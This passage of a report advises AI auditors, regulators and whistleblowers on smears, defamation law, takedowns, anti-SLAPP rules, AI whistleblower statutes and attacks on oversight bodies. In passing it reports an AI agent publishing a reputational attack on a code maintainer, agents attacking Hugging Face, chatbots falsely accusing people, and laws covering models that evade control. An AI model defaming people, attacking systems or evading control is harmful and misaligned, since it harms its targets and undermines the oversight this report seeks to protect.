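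Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act warned about this from the start. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) accepted that non-consensual intimate images do serious harm, but called the law a "weapon of mass censorship". Platforms risk a large fine for leaving an image up, while the Act protects them from liability for removing too much in good faith. It has no procedure for the person who posted the material to contest its removal, and no specific penalty for a false request. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the result was a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She also expected the government to be more lenient with platforms close to it.

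An audit report contains no nudity, so a false request against it under this law should fail. Copyright complaints are a greater danger to written work. In the United States, the author can send a counter-notice, and the platform must normally restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. That is too late if a regulator needs the report within days. The organisation should therefore keep its reports on its own website and send them directly to the people who must act on them, so that the reports still reach those people if a platform removes a post.

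Europeans have a fair chance of getting a platform's bad moderation decision reversed. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through internal complaints. Dispute bodies overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions in more than 1,800 cases in the first half of 2025. Accounts are harder to recover than posts. Appeals Centre Europe reports that in most suspension cases platforms cannot or will not supply the content it needs for an independent review.

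### False pages in search results and chatbot answers

An official who wants to know whether an auditor is reliable may ask a chatbot, which can pick up a false claim about the auditor from its training data or from a web search. A developer cannot easily delete a single claim from a trained model, so it may instead add a filter that stops the model from discussing the subject. If the chatbot found the claim through search, correcting or removing the page will usually change later answers.

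In August 2025 the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril discovered his name, photograph and an accurate biography on ArchZine, a website full of automatically generated articles that he had not written. *An AI slop farm stole my identity* (Kayser-Bril, 2025) describes how the false attribution spread as each system used the previous one as a source. Google News picked up the articles, a directory of journalists then added them to his profile, and ChatGPT, when asked about him, said that he worked for the site's Bulgarian owner.

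He tried nearly every available remedy. ArchZine ignored his email. Bing removed the articles from its search results, but Google refused and told him to prove that he did not work for ArchZine. Berlin's data protection authority forwarded his complaint to Bulgaria, and he heard nothing more. Finally he hired lawyers in Paris, who sent ArchZine's French office a letter listing the criminal penalties it faced. The letter cost him roughly two weeks' pay at the minimum wage, and the site promptly put another name on his profile.

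The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gave him stronger rights than he obtained in practice. People can ask an organisation to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, and it normally has a month to respond. It can refuse when the data is needed for freedom of expression, which a news site will often argue. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a person can have a search result removed by giving evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate, without first winning a court case against the publisher. The search engine can demand only evidence that the person could reasonably be expected to find. A letter from an auditor's real employer might therefore be enough to remove a page that invents a job for her from search results. An accusation of secret bribery would be much harder to disprove this way.

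AI companies accept complaints too. OpenAI, for example, has a form on which people can ask it to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. The privacy group noyb has disputed that blocking an answer is enough. In 2025 it filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. OpenAI replied that the error came from a version of ChatGPT it had since improved by adding web search. Search prevents some invented answers, but it makes a chatbot more dependent on whatever pages it finds.

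A colleague can check for problems every few months by asking several chatbots the questions an official might ask, such as whether the auditor has any conflicts of interest. The colleague should ask each question more than once, because answers vary, and save the full exchange with the date. If an answer is false, the colleague should follow any links in it to find the page the false claim came from.

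### What a defamation claim requires

In the United States, a person suing for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about her to at least one other person, was at fault, and harmed her reputation. Opinions do not count. A court would probably treat MJ Rathbun's accusation that Scott Shambaugh was "gatekeeping" as an opinion, but a claim that he had taken money to reject code would be a statement of fact. A statement can be defamatory even if almost nobody saw it, such as one made in a single email to a regulator.

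The level of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning the defendant did not take reasonable care. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to public figures. Both must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

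A senior regulator would almost certainly count as a public official. An evaluator who gives interviews about AI risk might be a public figure for that debate, while a colleague who only writes confidential reports probably would not. The rule makes it harder for prominent overseers to sue, but it also protects them when a well-known company sues over an honest mistake in a report.

English law is more favourable to claimants in that a defendant who relies on truth has to prove it. The claimant must still show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation, and normally has only a year to sue.

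A claimant who sues in the US may also have to give the defendant relevant emails and documents, and an auditor may hold confidential material from several companies. Even if she wins, the material she sued over may stay online. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and in 2018 California's Supreme Court ruled that Yelp did not have to obey an order to remove reviews that a lower court had found defamatory. Search engines and platforms sometimes act on such orders voluntarily.

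### Who is liable when AI wrote the falsehood

Few courts have ruled on false statements by chatbots. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist a false account of the radio host Mark Walters being accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT had carried warnings about errors, and Walters had not proved fault or damage.

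The outcome could be different in a case where people believed the AI. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a claim in Google's AI-written search summaries that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. An auditor who lost a client over a chatbot's answer would have similar evidence of damage. In the same year, a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. Meta settled a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its chatbot, so that case produced no ruling.

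Responsibility is less clear when an AI agent publishes the attack. An agent is not a legal person, so a target would have to sue the agent's operator, or perhaps the company that made the model. If MJ Rathbun's operator is telling the truth about his lack of involvement, a target would struggle to show that he knew any of the post was false, and a public figure might lose for that reason.

A private person would have a better case, since she might only need to prove negligence. A court could find that this operator was careless to leave the agent almost unsupervised and to keep the post online after complaints. He could argue that nobody had known an agent to attack someone in this way before, a defense that later operators will not have.

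Since January 2026, California law has barred people who develop, modify or use an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The claimant must still prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that he took reasonable care.

### Anonymous attackers and the police

To collect damages from an anonymous attacker, a claimant has to find him. In the United States she can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make a platform or internet provider disclose who controlled an account. Many state courts first require her to try to notify the anonymous person and to produce enough evidence to support her claim. The process takes time and money, and it may fail if the attacker gave the platform false details or lives in a country that will not cooperate. But the same requirements also protect an anonymous whistleblower whose employer wants to learn her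 name.

The police have powers that a private claimant lacks, but the results have been mixed. According to Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026), the British broadcaster Narinder Kaur reported more than 20 sexual deepfakes of herself to the police, who visited her several times but identified none of the people responsible. The accounts often disappeared after she reported them. In another British case, police arrested a man and seized devices holding thousands of fake explicit images and videos of politicians and celebrities. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to.

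An overseer should report threats, stalking and the publication of her address to the police, even though charges seldom follow, because her safety may depend on it and a police record can support a later court case. If she reports a written lie about her work, the police will usually tell her to find a lawyer.

### Lawsuits against overseers

A company can also sue an overseer, sometimes with good reason, as when her report wrongly says that the company hid a failed safety test. Typical signs of a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to silence criticism, are a claim for damages far beyond any plausible loss, several lawsuits over the same statement, and a suit against her personally when her employer published the report.

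Most US states have anti-SLAPP laws, but there is no federal one. California's lets the defendant ask a judge early on to dismiss a suit over speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has a reasonable chance of success. The request normally pauses the exchange of evidence, which is often the most expensive part of a suit, and a defendant who wins can recover legal fees. These laws also protect people who criticize overseers, so an evaluator who sued a blogger over harsh but honest criticism could end up paying the blogger's lawyers.

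The EU adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024 and gave member states until 7 May 2026 to put it into national law. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, order the claimant to deposit money for the defendant's costs, and penalise abusive lawsuits. The directive also lets EU courts refuse to recognise abusive judgments from outside the EU, which could matter to a European auditor of an American company. It applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element, so it might not cover a German company suing a German auditor in Germany over a purely local matter. Malta adopted its rules in 2024. Elsewhere, an auditor should ask a local lawyer what her country has adopted and whether it covers domestic cases.

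Companies can put legal pressure on critics without suing them. In 2025, during its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about a Californian AI safety bill, and accused the company of intimidation. OpenAI replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding such groups. Anti-SLAPP laws focus on lawsuits, so they may offer little help to someone who receives a subpoena.

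Oversight organisations can buy insurance that pays for a legal defence, and should do so before publishing anything contentious. They should check that the policy covers individual staff, former staff and the cost of answering subpoenas.

### Remedies compared

The costs in the table are rough, since lawyers' fees vary widely. A target can use several of these remedies at once, and most are easier to use if she has saved the original material.

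| Remedy | What it covers | Time | Cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply to a decision-maker | Any false accusation | Hours | Staff time | No direct tests. Experiments suggest that warnings reduce the effect of a fake but do not remove it |
| Public correction | Accusations that have already spread | Hours to days | Staff time | Little sign that corrections spread belief in a false claim |
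| Complaint under a platform's own rules | Impersonation, harassment and other banned content | Hours to months | Staff time, possibly a dedicated employee | YouTube closed 41 of the 43 channels that Mearsheimer's office found, but others remained |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act request | Intimate images and video, real or AI-made | 48 hours by law | Free | Most platforms have a form. No known test of removals since May 2026 |
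| Digital Services Act complaint | Anything illegal under EU or national law | Half an hour to several months | Free or a small fee | In HateAid's test, platforms removed 57% of posts after all remedies |
| Data protection request | Inaccurate personal data on websites, in search results and in AI answers | One month for a normal reply, longer if an authority gets involved | Free | Mixed. Bing granted Kayser-Bril's request, Google refused, and the authorities had not resolved his complaint after two months |
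| Lawyer's letter | Publishers with a known address and something to lose | Days to weeks | Moderate | Worked for Kayser-Bril after other routes failed |
| Defamation lawsuit | False statements of fact by a defendant she can identify | Often years | High | Can bring damages, but US platforms may not have to remove the material |
| Police report | Threats, stalking and some sexual deepfakes | Months, if police find a suspect | Free | 10% of women in the UN Women survey who reported abuse said charges had followed |
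| Anti-SLAPP motion | Weak lawsuits against an overseer over public statements | Usually months | High at first, but often recoverable | Depends on the court. Many US states have such laws, while the EU's rules are new |

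## Protecting whistleblowers

Most of these remedies are easier to use with an employer's help, but a whistleblower's employer may be the organisation she has accused. She is the most exposed overseer. She often acts alone, whereas an auditor usually has colleagues who ran the same tests and a firm that stands behind the report. Until someone checks her documents, people can judge her claims by little except whether she seems honest, so a smear on her character also makes her evidence less convincing.

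Her employer also holds her personnel record, including performance reviews, complaints from colleagues and perhaps a log of every file she opened. Most records contain something that sounds bad out of context, and an employer can mention it without releasing the rest. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, a few weeks after she opposed a product launch and warned about risks to children. OpenAI denied that her warnings were the reason and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Koch founded a group that campaigns for whistleblowers in AI. The article treats the case as part of a pattern, but the public facts are consistent with either side's account.

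### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The *Journal* did not name the researchers at first but later, citing anonymous sources, identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

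A week after the first report, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

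OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It called these a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule while doing their jobs as they understood them, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more strictly because of their views. A company with dangerous models has secrets to protect, including weaknesses in its own security, and it can't let every employee decide who should see them. But nobody outside the company can judge how serious the conduct was without knowing what the three researchers shared.

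This case matters here because an employer's description of a dismissal can affect people's standing, though no one has alleged that an AI-made smear played any part in it. "Breach of trust" suggests a character flaw without identifying an act. A regulator who later receives evidence from one of the three may question that person's honesty, even if the offence was sending a document without approval. Privacy and confidentiality may have limited what OpenAI could disclose, but it could still have said whether it was accusing the three of dishonesty or only of breaking a procedure.

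Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the three researchers' concern that communications about the firing had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They have a stake in this claim, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested it. The fear is plausible, though, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR was the problem may avoid talking to METR at all. A written rule on what staff may tell an outside evaluator would help employees and protect the company's secrets.

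### What the law protects

Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, but some of the most serious AI risks are not illegal. Newer laws are meant to fill this gap. The table shows the main ones as of early December 2026, along with the leading federal proposal.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Any employee may report a violation of law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues with power to investigate | Private lawsuit, damages, injunction and legal fees. State fine of up to $10,000 |
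| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff. Also relatives and helpers | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Employer, national authorities or the European AI Office. The public in some circumstances | Full compensation, interim relief, and immunity from liability for the disclosure |
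| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, in force since October 2026 | Employees of frontier developers, with extra terms for those who handle serious risks | Violations of law, or a danger from a catastrophic risk | Public bodies for violations. Managers or covered colleagues for dangers | State fine of up to $1,000 per violation, and injunctions |
| Illinois's SB 315, mostly in force from January 2027 | Employees in roles like those that California covers | Catastrophic risks and violations of the act | Internal channel or the attorney general's hotline, among others | Enforcement by the attorney general only |
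| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Current and former employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | Employer or government | Complaint to the Labor Department, then federal court. Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers another route more promising, because any employee can report that a large developer has misled the public about its safety practices.

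SB 53 also covers few companies. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and in January 2026 LawAI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI. Contractors generally have no protection, and neither do outside evaluation firms. The list of people to whom an employee can safely report doesn't include outside evaluators. If a safety researcher proved that he was fired for talking to METR, the law might still not help him unless he had also told a manager or a public authority.

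The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects many more people, but they must have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach of the law has occurred or is very likely, so a report of a grave danger that broke no rule might not be protected. A whistleblower can report to an authority without telling her employer first. She can go public if authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Each member state applies the directive through its own legislation, so she needs advice on her country's law.

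According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office and national authorities have started enforcing the AI Act. Protection for people who report violations of the act began on the day enforcement started. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but European officials have little power to save her job. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes the same weakness in US agencies that accept tips from abroad.

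Connecticut and Illinois copied much of California's law, but with differences that affect whistleblowers. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) counts a model's escape from control as a catastrophic risk only if it leads to another listed risk, such as a cyberattack. It also forbids rules and contracts that allow retaliation, rather than retaliation itself. In Illinois a whistleblower cannot sue under the new act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), so she depends on the attorney general to take up her case. New York's AI safety act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, but the state's general employment law protects people who report danger to the public.

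Congress has considered several proposals to protect AI whistleblowers, but none appears to have become law by early December. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and congress.wiki records no progress on it since. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has its own whistleblower provisions.

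Companies may worry that a standard as broad as "substantial and specific danger" would let any disgruntled employee give away trade secrets. Sayidali and colleagues answer that federal employees have had protection under this standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. That history is reassuring about the wording, but government offices usually have fewer commercial secrets to lose than AI developers do.

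A narrower bill could help people who evaluate AI under government contracts. It would protect contractors' staff from reprisals ordered by federal employees, and the Senate passed it in May (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill was on the House's schedule for 30 November, according to Newsroom America.

### Does an anonymous smear count as retaliation?

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a large Californian AI developer reports a dangerous model to the state's attorney general. Two weeks later, an anonymous account posts an AI-generated recording in which she seems to offer the company's secrets to a rival. Her employer says it knows nothing about the recording.

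SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate, but it doesn't cover strangers on the internet. The engineer would have to show that her employer was probably behind the recording and that her report was a contributing factor. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the developer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons, which would be nearly impossible for a forgery. But this helps her only with the employer's motive, and her main difficulty is finding out who made the recording. Even if she did, a smear that her managers ignored might not be enough, because California courts usually ask whether an act materially affected someone's job or prospects.

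The European Union's whistleblower directive requires member states to prohibit retaliation, including harm to a person's reputation, "particularly in social media". If the engineer worked in Europe and proved that she had made a report and then suffered harm, a court would have to presume that the harm was retaliation. "The person who has taken the detrimental measure" must then justify it, so someone still has to identify that person. The directive does not require an employer to prove that it did not write an anonymous post.

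The directive also requires that retaliation happen in a work-related context. A smear that the whistleblower's employer ordered through a contractor should qualify, because the definition includes indirect acts, but one by a stranger who dislikes critics of AI probably would not. The proposed federal act would leave the same problem, since it too is aimed at employers.

She could look for details in the recording that only her employer knew, such as a complaint in her personnel file or an internal name for a project. These would justify further investigation but would not prove that the company was responsible, because a colleague or a hacker could have leaked them. Payments or messages between the company and whoever made the recording would be much stronger evidence. To get them, she might first have to sue the anonymous poster, as people do in defamation cases. Even then, the company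 could blame a vendor, as Leading the Future did over Acutus.

Her position improves if the employer uses the smear against her. If the company suspended her because of the recording, the suspension would be its own act, and no one would need to trace the forger. In California, the company would have to justify the suspension once she showed that her report had contributed to it. She could also ask a court for a quick order to stop the retaliation, and the court would have to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. It would be much harder to hold the company liable if it secretly commissioned the recording and left her in her job.

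### Reporting anonymously

An attacker can't easily smear a whistleblower without knowing who she is. The AI Office runs an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to the providers it supervises. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, whistleblowers can use it anonymously and write in any official EU language. The tool encrypts reports, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explains that whistleblowers can answer further questions without revealing who they are. Many such systems do this by giving the sender a secret code for a private mailbox.

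Follow-up questions are valuable because a first report often leaves out something an investigator needs. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists the AI Office's deadlines: seven working days to confirm receipt, fourteen to state whether it can handle the case, and three months, or six in exceptional cases, to report on its follow-up.

Encryption hides a message from people who intercept it, but the contents can still identify the sender. In an invented example, a developer has 200 safety staff. Thirty worked on the model in question, six of those attended the meeting that the whistleblower's message describes, and one of the six had already objected to the launch. A manager who read the message could probably name her without any technical skill.

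This is a particular risk with the anonymous internal channels that large developers must provide in California. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, and that SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but if her employer identifies and punishes her, she can claim protection only if she had "reasonable cause" for that belief. In Europe, the directive still protects someone who reported anonymously and was later identified, as long as she met its ordinary conditions.

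Language models have made it easier to identify an anonymous writer. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) by having models match anonymous accounts with other profiles of the same people. At best, their system found 68% of the true matches, and about nine in ten of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of accuracy. The system relied largely on what people had mentioned about themselves, such as their work and interests.

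Those accounts often contained years of posts, and some belonged to people who had openly linked their profiles and so may have been less careful than a whistleblower would be. A two-page report reveals less, but an employer may have only a few dozen suspects to consider, rather than the whole internet, and years of their emails to compare with the report. It could also pick the wrong person, and a colleague would then suffer for a report she never made.

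Changing a few words in a report does little to protect a whistleblower from being identified. She should leave out personal stories and details that only she could know, unless the report depends on them. She should not write or disguise the text on a work computer or with a chatbot account that her employer can see. A trusted intermediary can also restate the facts in its own words.

### What an intermediary can verify

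An intermediary, such as a lawyer, a journalist or a non-profit group, can learn who the whistleblower is and vouch for some of what she says. The intermediary can check a contract or payslip to confirm that she worked for the company, and ask whether her job gave her access to the events she describes. It can compare her documents with one another and with public records, and look for a second insider who knows the same facts. It can also ask an independent expert whether the alleged danger is technically plausible, without telling the expert where the question came from.

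The result might be a sentence such as "a lawyer has confirmed that the author worked on model testing at the company until June". Readers learn a good deal from this, and it need not identify the author if many people fit the description. They still can't tell whether she left out an email that would change how they understand the events. Her name could also leak from the intermediary, so she should ask what it will store, who can see those records and how it would respond to a court order. Communications with a lawyer usually have the strongest legal protection, while the law on journalists' sources varies from place to place.

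Readers have good reason to trust an unnamed person less. They can't ask what she stands to gain, and if she never worked on the system she describes, the company can't point that out. An intermediary with a good reputation can partly make up for this. The *Wall Street Journal* relied on unnamed sources when it identified the three OpenAI researchers, who later confirmed the identification by publishing their letter.

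Anonymity works best when documents provide most of the evidence. If an internal test report contradicts a company's public statement, a regulator can demand the original from the company, so the name of the person who sent the copy hardly matters. A claim that rests on professional judgement, such as a prediction that the next model will be uncontrollable, is much weaker without a name and a record of relevant work. Coxon's warning was of this kind, and few people would have listened if it had been anonymous.

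The best choice for most insiders is to give their names to a lawyer but not to the public, at least at first. The regulator may not need their names either. Insiders can't regain their anonymity once they are publicly named, and they can still identify themselves later if the evidence proves too weak without them.

### A sequence for disclosure

Someone considering a disclosure can prepare in five steps. If people are in immediate danger, she may have to take several on the same day.

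1. **Get legal advice before copying anything.** The lawyer should work for her, since the company's lawyers represent the company. She needs to know whether the law covers her job, whether it covers her concern and which recipients are safe. She also needs to know what she may keep. In the EU, she is not liable for obtaining the information she reports unless the way she obtained it was a crime in itself. US trade secret law protects people who give secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. Taking more than she needs would give her employer a legitimate reason to dismiss her, and could make an honest report look like theft.

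2. **Leave the evidence with a second party.** Her lawyer can hold dated copies of whatever she may lawfully keep, so that losing her work account doesn't leave her with nothing. The file should include her own performance reviews and contract where the law allows. If the company later says that she was always a poor employee, a favourable review from the month before her report would be a useful answer.

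3. **Report to a named recipient.** With the lawyer's help, she should choose a recipient that the relevant law recognises, and find out which official or department will read the report. A dated acknowledgement can prove that the report came before any punishment. In California, posting on social media first is risky, because SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public.

4. **Prepare a statement.** It should fit on one page and separate what she saw from what she inferred. It should also disclose any shares she owns, any dispute with her employer and any help from a campaign group. The lawyer can check it for defamation and confidential material, and keep it ready in case her name leaks. The three OpenAI researchers published their letter a week after the first news of their dismissal, and early coverage carried the company's explanation without theirs. They may have needed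 that week for legal advice, which is a good reason to get it earlier.

5. **Arrange support for the months after publication.** She may lose her salary, her health insurance and most of her professional friends at once. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, but a less prominent employee can't rely on that. Before she reports, she should know how long her savings will last, who will read the abuse for her and who might employ her next.

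EU governments must offer whistleblowers free, independent advice, and may add financial or psychological support during legal proceedings. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees only to a whistleblower who wins, so she may have to pay for a lawsuit long before then. A legal defence fund can cover those costs. If the fund takes donations from her former employer's competitors, she should be the first to disclose them.

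## Keeping an oversight body working under attack

Protecting individual overseers does not guarantee that their organisation will keep producing findings. Two American bodies that worked on false information lost much of their capacity under attack, one in 2022 and the other by 2024. Neither oversaw AI, and there is no sign that AI played much part in the attacks. The cases are still useful because smears were only one of several problems, and protections against smears do little about an expired grant or a badly planned launch.

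### The Disinformation Governance Board

The US Department of Homeland Security announced the Disinformation Governance Board in late April 2022 and suspended it three weeks later. The board was supposed to coordinate how the department's agencies responded to disinformation, such as a fake video telling people how to get disaster aid. Its executive director was Nina Jankowicz, who had studied Russian information operations.

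Much of what followed was a reputational attack. The Los Angeles Times' *As disinformation board's leader, she faced crush of online abuse* (2022) reports that several news sites circulated a misleading claim that Jankowicz wanted the power to edit other people's Twitter posts. She also received emails threatening rape and murder. In Michigan Public's *She joined DHS to fight disinformation* (2022), she said she had reported a death threat on all but at most three days of those three weeks, and that people had doxxed her and her family.

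But some of the board's opponents had serious objections. According to Protect Democracy (2022), which had joined them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which both defend free speech, wrote to the department about the board within days of the announcement and later welcomed advice to drop it. Grassley and Hawley (2022), two Republican senators, cited leaked documents that they said contradicted the homeland security secretary's testimony about the board's role. Some Republicans called the board a "Ministry of Truth", which was harsh but ordinary political rhetoric.

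The department made mistakes too. PolitiFact described the secretary's announcement, which came during a hearing mostly about immigration, as "seemingly unplanned". Jankowicz acknowledged that the name sounded scary and that the department's silence had let other people "fill in the blanks".

She said three things other than the harassment finally made her resign: she doubted that the department was up to the task, the board's future was uncertain, and she was about to have a baby. Two officials told the Los Angeles Times that the secretary had suspended the board because its hostile reception was distracting the department from its other work on disinformation. In August the department closed the board for good. CNN (2022) reports that the department's advisers had found "no need" for a separate board, though they called the underlying work "critical".

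Closing the board may therefore have been a reasonable decision. More was lost when the controversy reached work that had continued under other names. ProPublica found that one DHS office told staff to put "sensitive" topics, including disinformation, on "immediate hold". The department froze millions of dollars in research contracts and cancelled a project to protect election workers from threats and doxxing. It issued six national warnings about terrorism fuelled by disinformation in the first 13 months of the Biden administration, but only one in the next eight months, a fall of almost three quarters in the monthly rate.

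That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the quieter period began about two months before the public knew about the board, and there may have been fewer threats to warn about. DHS denied that it had retreated, and ProPublica acknowledged that nobody knows whether the abandoned projects would have made much difference. Still, a former senior official said the department's reaction to criticism was "to shut it all down". An AI regulator could limit this kind of damage by deciding in advance which work will continue if it has to give up a controversial project.

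### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, was a team of about eight people who studied the abuse of social media. In 2020 it helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that tracked rumours about voting and sometimes reported posts to the platforms.

According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*, researchers analysed 22 million tweets containing relevant keywords or links and identified 2,890 tweet addresses that might break Twitter's rules. Twitter then decided what to do about them. Critics later claimed that the partnership had censored all 22 million tweets. In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026), Renée DiResta traces this false claim to the Foundation for Freedom Online, which in 2026 published the article portraying METR as part of a partisan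 class of AI overseers. DiResta is not a neutral source, because she was the Observatory's research manager and a defendant in the litigation that followed. If she is right, an organisation that helped start the campaign against the Observatory has already turned its attention to AI evaluators.

Lawsuits and official inquiries also damaged the Stanford Internet Observatory. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that conservative groups sued the Observatory and its researchers three times. A House committee also demanded documents and published the names of students who had worked on the projects. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* quotes a newspaper report that two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions of dollars.

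A lawsuit can also stop a target from answering a smear. DiResta says that, four times in one opinion, a federal judge attributed words to her that she had never said. She felt unable to correct him in public because he was also hearing the case against her.

That judge dismissed the case in July 2026, more than three years after America First Legal, a conservative legal group, had filed it. An appeals court agreed on 24 November. The plaintiff, a health activist, had no standing to sue because she could not trace Facebook's restrictions on her page to the researchers, according to the opinion quoted in DiResta's *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). The exchange of evidence turned up no communication about her between the partnership and Facebook. The ruling cleared the researchers of causing her injury, but it did not decide whether academics should report lawful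 posts to platforms, a question on which people can reasonably disagree.

The victory came too late to save the team. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the founding director had left, Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract, and remaining staff had been told to look for other jobs. Platformer's sources said election research would end. Work on child safety, which had attracted much less hostility, continued under another professor.

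The Stanford Internet Observatory disputed the usual explanation in an undated statement, saying that the university had not shut it down or dismantled it "as a result of outside pressure". It said the founding director had stepped back for personal reasons and the founding grants were running out. But its funding problems are hard to separate from the attacks, because it had reportedly struggled to raise money in an increasingly hostile climate. Even a funder who believed none of the accusations could prefer to avoid a grant that might bring a subpoena.

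The Observatory also made at least one error in its own defence. Its fact sheet said the partnership had not recommended any actions to platforms, but the appeals court found that participants "sometimes recommended actions". The error was small, since the platforms usually did nothing in response, but critics who find one false statement in a correction will use it to dismiss the rest.

### Officials who left their jobs

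Neither case shows how often harassment drives people out of their jobs. Better figures exist for US election offices, because there are thousands of these offices and researchers have tracked them since the disputed 2020 election.

The newest survey is the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026). The center, a policy institute that campaigns on voting rights, emailed 8,760 local officials early in 2026 and received 834 replies. Of those who replied, 32% had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. The figure was 38% a year earlier, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), which also reports that more than half of officials now fear such treatment will make it harder to keep or recruit staff.

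The survey's stated margin of error is 3 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error. Fewer than one in ten officials answered. As in the UN Women survey, victims may be more likely to reply, and people who have quit can't be reached. If the worst-treated people leave, the share reporting abuse can fall even if the public behaves no better.

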